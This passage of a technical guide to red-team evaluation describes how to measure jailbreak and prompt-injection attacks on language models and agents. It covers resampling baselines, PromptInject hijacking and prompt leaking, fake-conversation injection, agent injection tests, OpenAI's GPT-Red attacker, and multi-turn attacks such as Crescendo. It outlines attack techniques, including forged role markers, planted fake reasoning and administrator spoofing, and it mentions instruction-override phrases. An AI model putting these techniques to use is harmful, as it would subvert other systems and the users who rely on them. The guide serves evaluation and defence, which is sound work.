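This is possible because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. Suppose one request works 40% of the time and another never works. The one-shot average is 20%, and the expected best-of-49 ASR is about 50%. If a higher temperature changes the rates to 35% and 5%, the average is still 20%, but the second request now has a 92% chance of working at least once in 49 tries, so the expected best-of-49 ASR rises to about 96%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. Many requests became less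 likely to succeed on any one try, but more of them went from practically no chance of success to a slight one. On the 7B chat model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings can also have some effect of their own.

If retries help this much, plain requests might work as well as a jailbreak. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues reported a one-shot baseline of 0.31 for Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled the same unmodified prompts 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, the ASR was 0.83. (They give the model as Llama 2 7B, though their appendix mentions the 13B version for these prompts.) The best jailbreak in the original study, LAA, which adds a template and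 uses random search to find a suffix, scored 0.88 on Llama 2. Most of the others scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 is weak evidence that LAA works better. But a score of 0.6 is unimpressive for a jailbreak, because resampling the plain prompts may achieve more.

A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, and an attacker may not be able to set it. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They sent each of their 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times. The model had complied with none of them on a single try. Over 100 tries, it complied at least once with 50% of them according to the language-model judge, and with about 42% according to an informal manual check. The rate was 100% under a cruder judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but some of the responses it counted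 as compliant were incoherent.

The judge's accuracy matters more as *K* grows because every extra response is another chance for a mistake. Suppose that a target never complies and that a judge wrongly marks 1% of its responses as successful attacks. If the mistakes are independent, the same formula gives a false ASR of 98% after 392 tries.

### Test prompts that break no policy

Another weakness of the 0.83 and 0.88 scores is that many of the 160 prompts were not really harmful. Chu and colleagues assembled ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. They picked some from earlier datasets, generated others automatically and screened those by hand, and two annotators checked that every question belonged in its category. Yet the eight models answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts without a jailbreak, and in some categories the figure was above 80%. Rates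 this high mean that either the models were very unsafe or the prompts were a poor test.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and concluded that the test was at fault. One prompt in the adult-content category asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and answering it would not break the policies under any reasonable reading. In the political category, they compared all ten prompts with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several of the prompts asked only whether the model could do something forbidden, and did not ask it to do so. Llama 3 replied to one of these by asking the user for more details. Chu and colleagues had concluded from the high success rates in this category that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were failing to enforce an explicit ban, but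 the prompts can't support that conclusion.

Harmless prompts raise every attack's score and make attacks look more alike. Suppose that 48 of 160 prompts are harmless and the target always answers them. An attack that succeeds on half of the 112 harmful prompts scores 65% instead of 50%, and one that succeeds on none of them scores 30% instead of 0%.

Before looking at any results, the tester should read each prompt beside the policy and remove it if the policy allows a full answer. The tester should not delete every prompt that the target answers when asked outright, because some of those answers may be real violations. These are probably the most urgent ones to fix, since anyone can get them without an attack. Removing near-duplicates also helps, because they give one topic too much weight. Chu and colleagues counted 24 questions about bombs in AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built to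 test GCG, and Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of it because of such repetition.

### The baseline to run

Starting with a clean set of requests, the tester sends each one unchanged, in a new conversation, under the system prompt, settings and filters in the threat model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting both the result of a single try and a repeated baseline with the same generation settings and number of responses as the attack. For a PAIR run with up to 90 queries, that means 90 plain tries per request. If an attacker finds a GCG suffix on another model and sends it to the target once, the fair comparison is one plain try. PAIR also has to run an attacker model, and GCG has to compute gradients. Matching the number of responses doesn't account for this extra computation, so the report should list it separately.

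The tester should keep all the responses and not stop at the first success. Hughes and colleagues did stop there, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out, which saves money but leaves less information about how often each request works. With *M* stored responses to a request, *k* of them successful, the chance that a random selection of *K* contains at least one success is

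1 − C(*M* − *k*, *K*) / C(*M*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the fraction is zero if there are fewer than *K* failures. *Depth, Not Breadth* uses this formula for its own best-of-*N* results. If one response in 90 succeeded, for example, the chance for ten tries is 11%. Averaging over the requests gives the ASR for every *K* up to 90 from a single set of data, with no assumption about how *p* varies between requests.

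The same judge should score the plain responses and the attack's responses, and a person should read at least some of the apparent successes from each. The tester can then plot both ASRs against *K*. The attack's added effect at each *K* is the gap between the two curves, which may shrink to nothing as *K* grows.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N, which retries a request with random changes to its text, as a stronger baseline than plain resampling. It is worth including if the attacker in the threat model can edit the request, because the changes take no skill. It is also cheap. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on a run against GPT-4o that made up to 100 tries at each of 159 requests and succeeded on half of them.

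## Testing whether a model can be diverted from its task

The hijacking test that Perez and Ribeiro published in 2022 is still one of the easiest to build. Their program, PromptInject, makes each test case by filling in a template. It starts from a base task, which is an application's prompt with a gap for the user's text, like the grammar corrector's. The attack fills the gap with an instruction to disregard the task and a target string for the model to print. It may also add delimiters, such as a row of repeated symbols or a word that marks the end of a section. These make the developer's text look finished, so the model may treat what follows as a new instruction.

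Because these parts are separate, a tester can change one and keep the others. For example, when testers changed only the target string, GPT-3 printed hostile sentences less often than a harmless one. The wording of the instruction, the delimiters and the model's sampling settings can each be varied on their own too. Small differences may be due to the choice of tasks, though. With 35 base tasks, each is worth almost three percentage points, so two or three that happen to suit one delimiter could make it look better than another.

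Perez and Ribeiro also warned that unskilled attackers could exploit GPT-3's random sampling. An attack that rarely works may never succeed in a test with 35 tasks but could succeed many times in a busy application.

The position of the user's text in the prompt may matter too. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025), which used PromptInject to test other models, distinguishes prompts that end with the user's text from prompts that put it in the middle. When it is in the middle, more of the developer's text follows the attack, which might bring the model back to its task. It makes sense to test the layout the real application uses.

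PromptInject is still used as an automated check on models newer than GPT-3. Garak, a scanner that runs known attacks against a model, includes it as a set of probes. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed 253 of 256 tests on one of these probes, a failure rate of 1.2%.

### Matching the output to the target string

Scoring this kind of test requires no judgement about harm, because the tester knows in advance what a hijacked model should print. The tester can check for that output in more than one way.

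Exact matching counts an attack as successful only if the output is the target string and nothing else. It misses a hijacked model that adds a polite opening, drops a full stop, or does both its own task and the attacker's. Approximate matching might ignore capitals and punctuation, look for the target anywhere in the output, or accept any output that is similar enough by some measure. This catches most of the hijacks that exact matching misses, but it can also count a model that did its job properly as hijacked.

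Suppose a user gives the grammar corrector an instruction to print a line about the weather. A model that stays on task should correct any mistakes in the instruction and return it. The output then contains the line about the weather, so a search for the target string would wrongly report a hijack, though exact matching would not. The same false alarm could occur if the target string is a name or code that a translator would leave unchanged, or if a model quotes the instruction while declining to follow it.

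One remedy is to split the target into two halves and have the injected instruction ask the model to join them, so that copying the input doesn't produce the target. But a weak model may try to obey and join them wrongly, which the test would record as resistance. For a few hundred outputs, reading the matches is probably easier.

A control run with no injection can rule out some false alarms but not others. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) reports a hijacking test in which success meant abandoning the task and printing a marker. None of the four models printed the marker without an injection, and the paper concludes that every reported success was a real injection. This control rules out the marker appearing by chance, but it can't rule out copying, because without an injection the input contains no marker to copy. A better control for copying would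 put the marker in the user's text as ordinary data, with no instruction attached.

The same study helps show how much delimiters contribute. Handlebars, a tool for inserting data into templates, can insert a user's text raw or escape it by replacing characters that have a special meaning in web pages, such as angle brackets. Escaping can break a forged role marker that uses those characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the injected instruction in 97% of trials with raw text and 91% with escaped text. The figures were 96% and 94% for GPT-4.1 mini, and 68% and 54% for GPT-4o mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed it.

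Escaping helped only a little. Either the instruction mostly worked without a convincing marker, or many of the forged markers used characters that escaping doesn't change. Newer models also weren't consistently harder to hijack. GPT-4.1 mini is much newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was just as easy to hijack. A developer who assumes that text-only hijacking ended with GPT-3 could be badly wrong about the model they are using.

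### Prompt leaking

PromptInject also tests prompt leaking. As Shayegani and colleagues describe it, the attacker puts a different instruction in the same gap and tries to make the model print part or all of the application's prompt. A competitor could use a leaked prompt to copy the product, and an attacker could use it to plan a better hijack.

Leaking is harder to score than hijacking because the target string is the developer's prompt, which may be several pages long. Exact matching would miss a model that reveals everything except one sentence. A looser rule needs a threshold for how much overlap counts as a leak, and the choice of threshold can change the result. If it is too low, a grammar corrector that introduces itself as a grammar corrector might count as a leak. Some testers put a canary, a random string that would not normally appear in an answer, in the prompt and search the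 output for it. This makes false positives very unlikely, but it misses a model that paraphrases its instructions or reveals only the part without the canary.

Which part leaks also matters. A test that treats all words alike would give the same score to a model that reveals its greeting and one that reveals a password.

separate figures for secrets and for everything else.

A model can be very easy to trick into leaking its instructions. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) found that a jailbreaking prompt extracted those instructions in 88.54% to 95.31% of cases, depending on the category of app. Developers should therefore probably assume that users can read the system prompt, and keep secrets out of it.

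### One attack for many tasks

An attacker who targets a live product often hasn't seen its system prompt and needs a text that works whatever the task is. A tester should therefore adjust the attack's wording on some tasks and report its success rate on others. If the tester adjusts the wording until it works on 35 tasks and reports the success rate on those same 35, that rate will overstate how well the attack works on unseen tasks.

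*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* describes a public competition in which people could try any attack they could think of, rather than follow a fixed template like PromptInject's. The paper also names the types of attack that resulted. A Simple Instruction Attack contains only an instruction, such as one to print a given phrase. A Context Ignoring Attack adds a second instruction to ignore the others. Testers can easily check whether the extra instruction has any effect by running both. If the simple attack works just as often, the model doesn't follow its original task very reliably.

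The competition's paper arranges 29 such techniques in an ontology, a map of how they relate. Damianakis and Psounis note that the ontology links them by "kind-of" and "part-of" relations, and that most of them describe how someone builds the attack text. A Context Ignoring Attack, for example, has a Simple Instruction Attack as one of its parts. A prompt can therefore belong under several headings and count toward the success rate of each. The list is still useful for checking whether a test set leaves out a whole type of attack.

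### Single prompts that imitate a conversation

*Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) describes a later design, in which the attacker's message includes a made-up reply from the assistant, followed by what looks like a new request from the user. The model may treat the original task as finished and go on to the new request.

The paper tests three versions of the fake-conversation attack. Scenario-Tailored Injection writes a fake reply to suit the application's task. Generalized Injection uses a refusal as the fake reply, so the same attack can follow almost any task. Template-Free Injection doesn't use the chat template. The baseline, an older method that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, worked 78.7% of the time on GPT-4o, 77.5% on GPT-4o mini and 69.3% on Qwen 2.5. With a fake conversation, the success rate on Qwen 2.5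 reached 84.5%.

According to the paper, attacks work better the more closely they resemble natural dialogue, but the evidence is mixed. Generalized Injection beat the Template-Free version by 4.0% on ChatGPT but by 1.7% on Qwen, where the baseline's standard deviation was 2.3 points. The fake conversation clearly beats the baseline on Qwen, but the ranking of the different versions could be noise.

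Forged dialogues resemble multi-turn attacks because a good forgery gives the model much the same sequence of tokens as a real exchange, but the attacker sends only one message. In a real conversation, the target writes the earlier replies and has a chance to refuse each time, while a forgery skips those chances. A developer can also block many forgeries by stripping role markers from users' text, which would do nothing against an attacker who really holds the conversation. Success rates from forged dialogue therefore belong with the single-prompt results.

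### Testing an agent

With an agent, the attacker can hide instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the attack succeeds if the agent acts on them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a dentist's appointment in their email and add it to their calendar (the user task). The tester needs a way to check that the agent has done this, such as looking for a calendar entry with the right date, and should first run the task several times without an attack. If the agent finds the appointment in only half of those runs, the results under attack will be hard to interpret.

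The tester then picks an injected goal, such as forwarding a bank statement to an outside address. As in other hijacking tests, the goal should be something the agent would do if the user asked, and the agent must have the tools to do it.

The tester next defines the surface, which is the text that the attacker controls. Here it could be the body of one email. In *GPT-Red*, a paper on an automated attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) allowed changes to a single tool response or a small number of unimportant files, but not to privileged files such as the user's own instructions to the agent. They rejected attacks that broke these limits, because an attacker who can rewrite anything will succeed and the tester will learn little from it.

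The agent also has to read the planted text. If it finds the appointment in the first email and never opens the one containing the attack, the attack fails, but this doesn't show whether the agent would have resisted it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing in advance where to insert the text, often at a particular tool call, and letting the agent continue from there. The success rate then measures how often the attack works on agents that encounter it. The risk to real users also depends on how often their agents would encounter it.

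The tester then checks the final state of the simulated mailbox. The agent's own account isn't enough, because the agent could forward the statement without mentioning it or claim to have sent something it didn't. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment for agents, checks whether the agent ran the injected tool or whether the injection compromised internal data, as *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) explains. One of that paper's three test attacks still uses Perez and Ribeiro's phrase from 2022.

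The last check is whether the user's task still got done. Together, the two checks give four outcomes:

| | User's task done | User's task not done |
|---|---|---|
| **Injected goal achieved** | The calendar is right and the statement is gone. The user may never notice. | The statement is gone, but the missing entry gives the user a reason to look. |
| **Injected goal not achieved** | The agent ignored the attack. | The agent may have stopped out of caution, become confused, or failed for some unrelated reason. |

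A test that reports only the attack success rate combines the two columns. An agent that stops working whenever it sees something odd would look better than it is, and the result wouldn't distinguish attacks that users notice from attacks that they don't.

*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examines this difference in AgentDojo by comparing the share of user tasks an agent completes with and without an attack. All five attacks lowered this share, and the more successful ones tended to lower it more, since carrying out the injected task can interfere with the user's. The paper's own attack, ICoA, made agents more likely to return to the user's task afterwards. On Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded about as often as ChatInject but preserved 11.4 percentage points more of the agent's useful work, a difference that the attack success rate alone would not show.

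Some agents follow injected instructions and still complete the user's task, which can hide the attack even if the attacker does nothing to conceal it. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, and it often carried out the injected instructions as if they were a legitimate part of that task. The results also depend on the method of checking. A rule-based check counted 15.4% of all attacked runs as compromised, about four points below the language-model judge's figure. The gap was far larger when measuring how often GPT-4o mini completed the user's tasks. With no attack, its completion rate was 77.5% according to the judge and 37.5% according to executable tests. Both rates fell under attack, to 62.6% and 31.7%.

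### Attacks that leave the task in place

So far the injected goal has been separate from the user's task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a study with code from Amazon, tests attacks that change a decision within the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel within the limit set by the company's travel policy. A hotel's web page could include a false statement that the limit has gone up. If the agent believes it, it still books a hotel but goes over the real limit.

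This makes it harder to say what counts as an attack, because agents are supposed to use information from web pages and the false statement needn't look like an instruction. The paper counts planted text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In each of the benchmark's 90 cases, the user's request specifies which source has that authority. In the hotel example, that would be the travel policy, so the hotel has no authority to set the limit.

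The study ran five language models in three tool-using environments and compared attacks on the agent's objective with attacks on five other parts of the task. With no defence, attacks on three of these parts (the decision rules, the actions available to the agent and the state of the task) had a higher average success rate than attacks on the objective.

One defence detected and removed planted text, which cut the success rate of attacks on the objective to 2.4%. Attacks on the agent's observations still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and attacks on the state 12.1%. Another defence restricted which tools the agent could use. It only reduced the overall attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the agent generally used the tools that the task called for, but with the wrong values. A developer who tested these defences only with separate injected goals could easily conclude that they worked.

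Scoring has the same problem, because a check for unexpected tool calls would not flag the hotel booking. The tester has to work out the correct decision in advance and compare the agent's choice with it.

### Training a model to attack

Fixed attacks become less effective as developers train models against them. OpenAI responded by building GPT-Red, a model trained to find new prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues started with GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders learn by competing.

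Each round begins with a scenario consisting of a conversation, some files and a defender. The training program picks where the attack goes and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to post a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red writes an attack and tries it on the defender. It may then receive a full record of what the defender did, feedback from judge models and the probabilities of the defender's tokens. It revises the attack and tries again until it settles on one or runs out of time.

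The program discards the trial runs and uses only the final attack. It checks that the attack obeys the limits, inserts it and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red receives a reward only if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. The defender receives a reward only if it resists the attack and completes its original task. Without the second condition, the defender could learn to ignore everything its tools return, which would protect it from attacks but make it useless.

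When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow type of attack. Training it against a varied group pushed it to search for each defender's weaknesses. In one early run against nine models, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. Tests that replay attacks found against another model may therefore miss weaknesses specific to the model being tested.

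GPT-Red's attacks also became more elaborate during training. Early on, it wrote crude instructions to ignore what came before. Later it learned to plant text that resembled the defender's private reasoning, and defenders treated that text as their own earlier reasoning. This attack is similar to the fake conversation because both forge text that the model is supposed to have written.

### GPT-Red against human testers

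OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the attacking model GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes that competition, in which an attack had to make the agent both take a harmful action and conceal it. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and human testers on 13%.

GPT-Red's lead over humans comes partly from its training and partly from being able to try attacks on the defender and revise them. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender. It did much better once it could test and revise its attacks, though not as well as GPT-Red. A team without GPT-Red could therefore get some of the benefit by giving an ordinary model the same access.

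Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because humans may think of scenarios or types of attack it would not consider. In the competition scenarios, someone had already chosen the setting and the goal.

GPT-Red has also attacked a live agent, which Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. For the price cut, it used false information to make its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. This test covered one system and three goals, so it doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that attacks can carry over from a simulation to a real system.

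GPT-Red's main gap is multi-turn attacks. Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on these, on images and on jailbreaks than on other attacks. Some of its training scenarios let it build up a conversation with the defender, but its basic method is attacker-side iteration. A model that resists GPT-Red has passed a hard test of single injections but may still fail over a long conversation.

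### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and then reported several results for it. How the attacks were chosen for each test explains the apparent inconsistencies between these results.

GPT-5.6 resisted the smallest share of attacks when Wallace and colleagues picked them to be difficult. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets, and all of agentic coding, out of training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, after a person checked one apparent failure and found a grading error. Those attacks had been written beforehand and could not adapt to GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same type of scenario, it succeeded in just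 under 4% of attempts.

That last figure is an average over attempts, while the 84% against GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so the two don't show that training cut the success rate from 84% to 4%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports direct and indirect injection separately. On indirect attacks, the defender's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The earlier failure rate matches the attack success rate that TechRepublic reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. On direct attacks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 99.99%. OpenAI also dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models had nearly solved them.

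The indirect score is an average over queries to the defender, so it doesn't mean that 99.79% of scenarios are safe from a persistent attacker. If each query independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 queries. The chance would be lower in most scenarios if the successes were concentrated in a few weak ones, but we can't tell from the average whether they are.

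The system card also describes tests of dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra and read a lot of email. In one test, each agent received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attack emails in 100 runs succeeded. In another, GPT-Red revised a single email in response to the agent's behaviour, and each new version went to an agent that had not seen the earlier ones. GPT-Red made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 separate chains and never succeeded.

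These are strong results, but they don't rule out a low success rate. Attempts within a chain build on each other, so it is safer to treat the sample as 100 chains than as 2,638 attempts. If each chain had a 3% chance of succeeding, all 100 would still fail about 5% of the time.

Human testers did find some weaknesses in dots. OpenAI changed the rules on when the agents must ask for confirmation, and the changes fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. At launch, it was still working on known vulnerabilities. It wrote that exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several surfaces. GPT-Red's two tests did not fully cover either condition. The first exposed an agent to many attacks in one run, and the second let the attacker adapt, but with a fresh agent each time. Evaluating an attacker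 who adapts while the agent remembers earlier messages would require a different test.

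## Building a multi-turn test

To build a multi-turn test, the tester has to define what the target receives at each turn and what the judge receives to decide whether the attack worked.

In *MT-JailBench*, as in the loop that Li and colleagues describe, the target *M* answers each message *q*ₜ given the history *H*ₜ₋₁:

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁).

The judge *E* then scores either the latest reply or the whole conversation against the attacker's goal *x*:

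*e*ₜ = *E*(*r*ₜ, *x*) or *e*ₜ = *E*(*H*ₜ, *x*).

Suppose a student gets the homework tutor, whose system prompt allows only hints, to write out one line of the solution per turn. No single reply contains the full solution, so a judge that reads only the last reply would miss the failure. A judge that reads the whole conversation could catch it, but might also attribute to the tutor lines that the student wrote.

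The history also has to contain the target's actual replies. In *SoK*, Li and colleagues don't count a single prompt with an invented dialogue as a multi-turn jailbreak. Edited histories are less clear-cut. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the target's refusals with harmless made-up replies before continuing, because they had noticed that a refusal in the history could reinforce later ones. This is useful for studying how a model works, but someone using an ordinary chat window can't do it. If the threat model is such a user, refusals should stay in the history unless the product lets users edit an earlier message.

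### Why earlier turns might weaken refusal

Multi-turn attacks may succeed because refusal weakens as a conversation gets longer, whatever the conversation is about. *SoK* tested this by pursuing the same goals in three ways: asking outright, repeating the request with small changes after each refusal, and using Foot-in-the-Door, an attack that starts with safe questions and gradually moves towards the goal. The repeated requests took about as many turns as Foot-in-the-Door. On GPT-4o, asking outright succeeded 12% of the time, repetition 18% and Foot-in-the-Door 71%. Three other models showed the same pattern.

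Extra turns alone therefore do little, but this comparison may exaggerate the benefit of gradual escalation. After the repeated requests, the conversation history is full of refusals, which may make the next refusal more likely.

Another experiment from *SoK*, which has less of this problem, used MRCJ, a scripted attack that asks a series of questions, each rated for how malicious it is, before making the real request. On Llama-3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions became steadily more malicious, 46% when they stayed mild and 48% when they came in random order. On two Vicuna models, mild and escalating questions worked equally well (96% on one model and 100% on the other), while random order cut the success rates to 24% and 28%. The choice and order of questions therefore matter, but an attack doesn't always need to escalate.

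Adding a single harmless exchange before a harmful request may make very little difference. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering how models refuse, placed a harmless question on the same topic and the model's answer before each harmful request. An internal signal associated with refusal was active for 93.0% of requests without the extra turn and 89.5% with it. These figures measure the signal, not how often the model refused.

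The model may also stop recognising the request as harmful because each message looks innocent. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of it hardened with circuit breakers, a form of training that interrupts harmful output. They first trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless single-turn exchanges using the model's representations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They then took five conversations in which the attack had succeeded and gave the model the final reply from each, varying how many of the earlier turns came before it. The more turns they included, the fewer of the reply's tokens the classifier tended to label as harmful.

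In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) tested three small open models against three attacks. As the turns accumulated, harmful and benign conversations seem to have become easier to tell apart from the models' representations, but these differences were only weakly related to whether the attack succeeded. A model might therefore represent a conversation as harmful and answer anyway.

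The two findings are compatible. Bullwinkel's classifier was trained on single-turn examples and used the target's reply, while Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest results from multi-turn examples and the attacker's latest message. A safety filter trained on single prompts could miss a warning sign present in the model. Husieva and Alvarez note that later messages may simply be more explicit, and their study doesn't identify what causes refusal to fail.

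A more psychological explanation is that the target's own replies commit it to going further. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), which introduced the Crescendo attack, compares it to the foot-in-the-door tactic, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested part of this idea by putting a whole conversation, including the target's replies, into one user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. This counts against the psychological explanation, at least for this family of models, because the model didn't seem to need to treat the earlier replies as its own.

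The content of the replies can still matter. When the researchers prevented the model from using its earlier replies, its representation of the final reply became more harmful in some conversations and barely changed in others. Li, Zhang and colleagues also found a steady drift away from representations associated with refusal as their conversations went on. But those conversations used role-play as well as an edited history, so the replies may not have caused the drift.

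Training may also leave models vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that developers often train refusal on short, single-turn conversations. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the original model. A direct test would train the same model with and without long conversations and compare the results.

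### Five attacks in one scheme

*MT-JailBench* divides a multi-turn attack into five modules: the judge, the strategy, message generation, refinement and flow control. The strategy is the general plan for the conversation, and message generation turns that plan into messages. Refinement rewrites a message that failed, and flow control decides what happens after each reply. The benchmark fits five published attacks into this scheme.

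Crescendo opens with a harmless question related to the goal and builds each new message on the target's replies. Chain of Attack plans a sequence of messages that get closer in meaning to the goal, then checks whether the replies do too. Foot-in-the-Door plans a path from a harmless request to the harmful one and can add a smaller step when the target refuses.

ActorBreaker, which some papers call ActorAttack, finds "actors" connected with the goal and plans a conversation around one of them. For a goal involving fraud, an actor might be a famous fraudster. X-Teaming uses cooperating models that write a persona, a situation and a turn-by-turn plan, then adapt the messages during the conversation.

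| | Judge | Strategy | Messages | Refinement | Flow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crescendo** | Five-point | Fixed | Written live | Rewrites using the target's reply | Retries after a refusal |
| **Chain of Attack** | Yes or no | Fixed | Planned | Rewrites while staying close to the original meaning | Advances, retries or goes back depending on similarity to the goal |
| **Foot-in-the-Door** | Yes or no | Fixed | Planned | Adds a smaller step or asks the target to bring its reply into line | Retries after a refusal |
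| **ActorBreaker** | Five-point | New for each goal | Planned | Rewrites using the target's reply and the plan | Retries after a refusal, then restarts with another actor |
| **X-Teaming** | Five-point | New for each goal | Written live | Rewrites using written criticism | Advances when the score beats the previous best, then restarts with another plan |

These are the benchmark's versions, and other implementations may differ. Crescendo's judge and retry rule, for instance, are the benchmark's own choices.

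### Choosing the judge and the strategy

The judge may both guide the attack while it is running and decide at the end whether it succeeded. A yes-or-no judge is simple, but it doesn't distinguish a flat refusal from a near success. A five-point judge gives 1 to a refusal and 5 to a reply that fully carries out the harmful request, so the flow controller can respond differently to a refusal and a near success.

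It is safer to use a different judge for the final score from the one that guides the attack. If one judge does both, the attack can keep changing its messages until the judge makes a mistake, which then counts as a success. A sharp drop in the success rate under another judge, as happened with some attacks in *MT-JailBench*, is a likely sign of this problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automated judges didn't always agree with the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out by hand the five attacks they studied most closely.

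A fixed strategy takes little effort and is easy to repeat. A strategy written for each goal may find approaches that a general template misses, but it requires more work by the attacker's model and often involves extra restarts.

A fixed strategy may also happen to suit one target. *SoK* tested this by varying how quickly MRCJ escalated over four steps while keeping the final level of malice the same. With equal steps, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on Llama-3 and 100% on Qwen2. With a pause after the first step and a large jump at the end, the rates were 96% and 28%. A tester who used only one of these schedules could therefore misjudge which model was safer. Equal steps worked best on average across seven models, so they are a reasonable default, but a comparison of models should include more than one schedule.

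### Writing the messages

The attacker can plan all the messages in advance or write each one after seeing the last reply. Planned messages can be sent unchanged to every target, which makes the test cheaper and easier to repeat. But an attacker following a plan can't take advantage of an unexpectedly helpful answer, and later messages may refer to information that the target never gave. If many transcripts contain these mismatches, a low success rate may be due more to the plan than to the target's resistance.

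Attack messages written live, during the conversation, can build on what the target said and respond to a refusal. They also make the test harder to repeat, because a small difference in one reply can change the rest of the conversation. For example, a polite deflection may lead the attacker onto a harmless topic, where the target has no reason to refuse.

Testers can use the same attack name for different methods. In the original Crescendo attack, the attacker's messages built on the target's replies, but *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) used a scripted version. The first four messages came from a prepared collection, with at most two substitutions depending on the target's replies, and the fifth ended with a fixed multiple-choice question. The script suited that study, which tested whether models still had knowledge that developers had tried to remove. But a model that resisted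 this script might not resist an attacker who writes each message freely.

### Repairing messages and deciding what to do next

When a message fails, the attacker can reword it or add a smaller step before it. Rewording keeps the conversation short, while a smaller step may help if the attacker asked for too much at once. Either can go wrong if the new message is so mild that it no longer serves the goal, because the model then stops refusing but its final answers are useless to the attacker. Chain of Attack tries to prevent this by keeping each new message close in meaning to the one it replaces.

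A flow controller that retries after every refusal is simple, but it has to recognise refusals. Foot-in-the-Door checks for stock phrases such as an apology, so it could count a polite change of subject as progress. X-Teaming requires a higher score before advancing, which is stricter but can use more queries on each turn. If most queries in a log are retries of the same message, the attack may have used up its query budget without testing a longer conversation.

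Settings for the same attack can differ a lot between papers. *PsychoPass* (2026) ran Crescendo in PyRIT, a red-teaming tool from Microsoft, with at most eight turns and two backtracks, where the attack returns to an earlier point and tries a different message. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used PyRIT, but allowed ten turns and ten backtracks.

Counting only the visible turns of a conversation misses some of the queries that some attacks send to the target. At each turn, Chain of Attack also gets a reply from the target without the history, to measure how much the history helps. The original Foot-in-the-Door tries out its opening message on the target before the recorded conversation begins.

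### Which modules make the most difference

*MT-JailBench* compared the modules by starting with Crescendo and replacing one module at a time with its equivalent from another attack. It replaced message generation first, kept the best version, and then did the same for refinement and flow control. Each attack targeted GPT-4o and could use up to five turns, 20 queries and three retries per turn.

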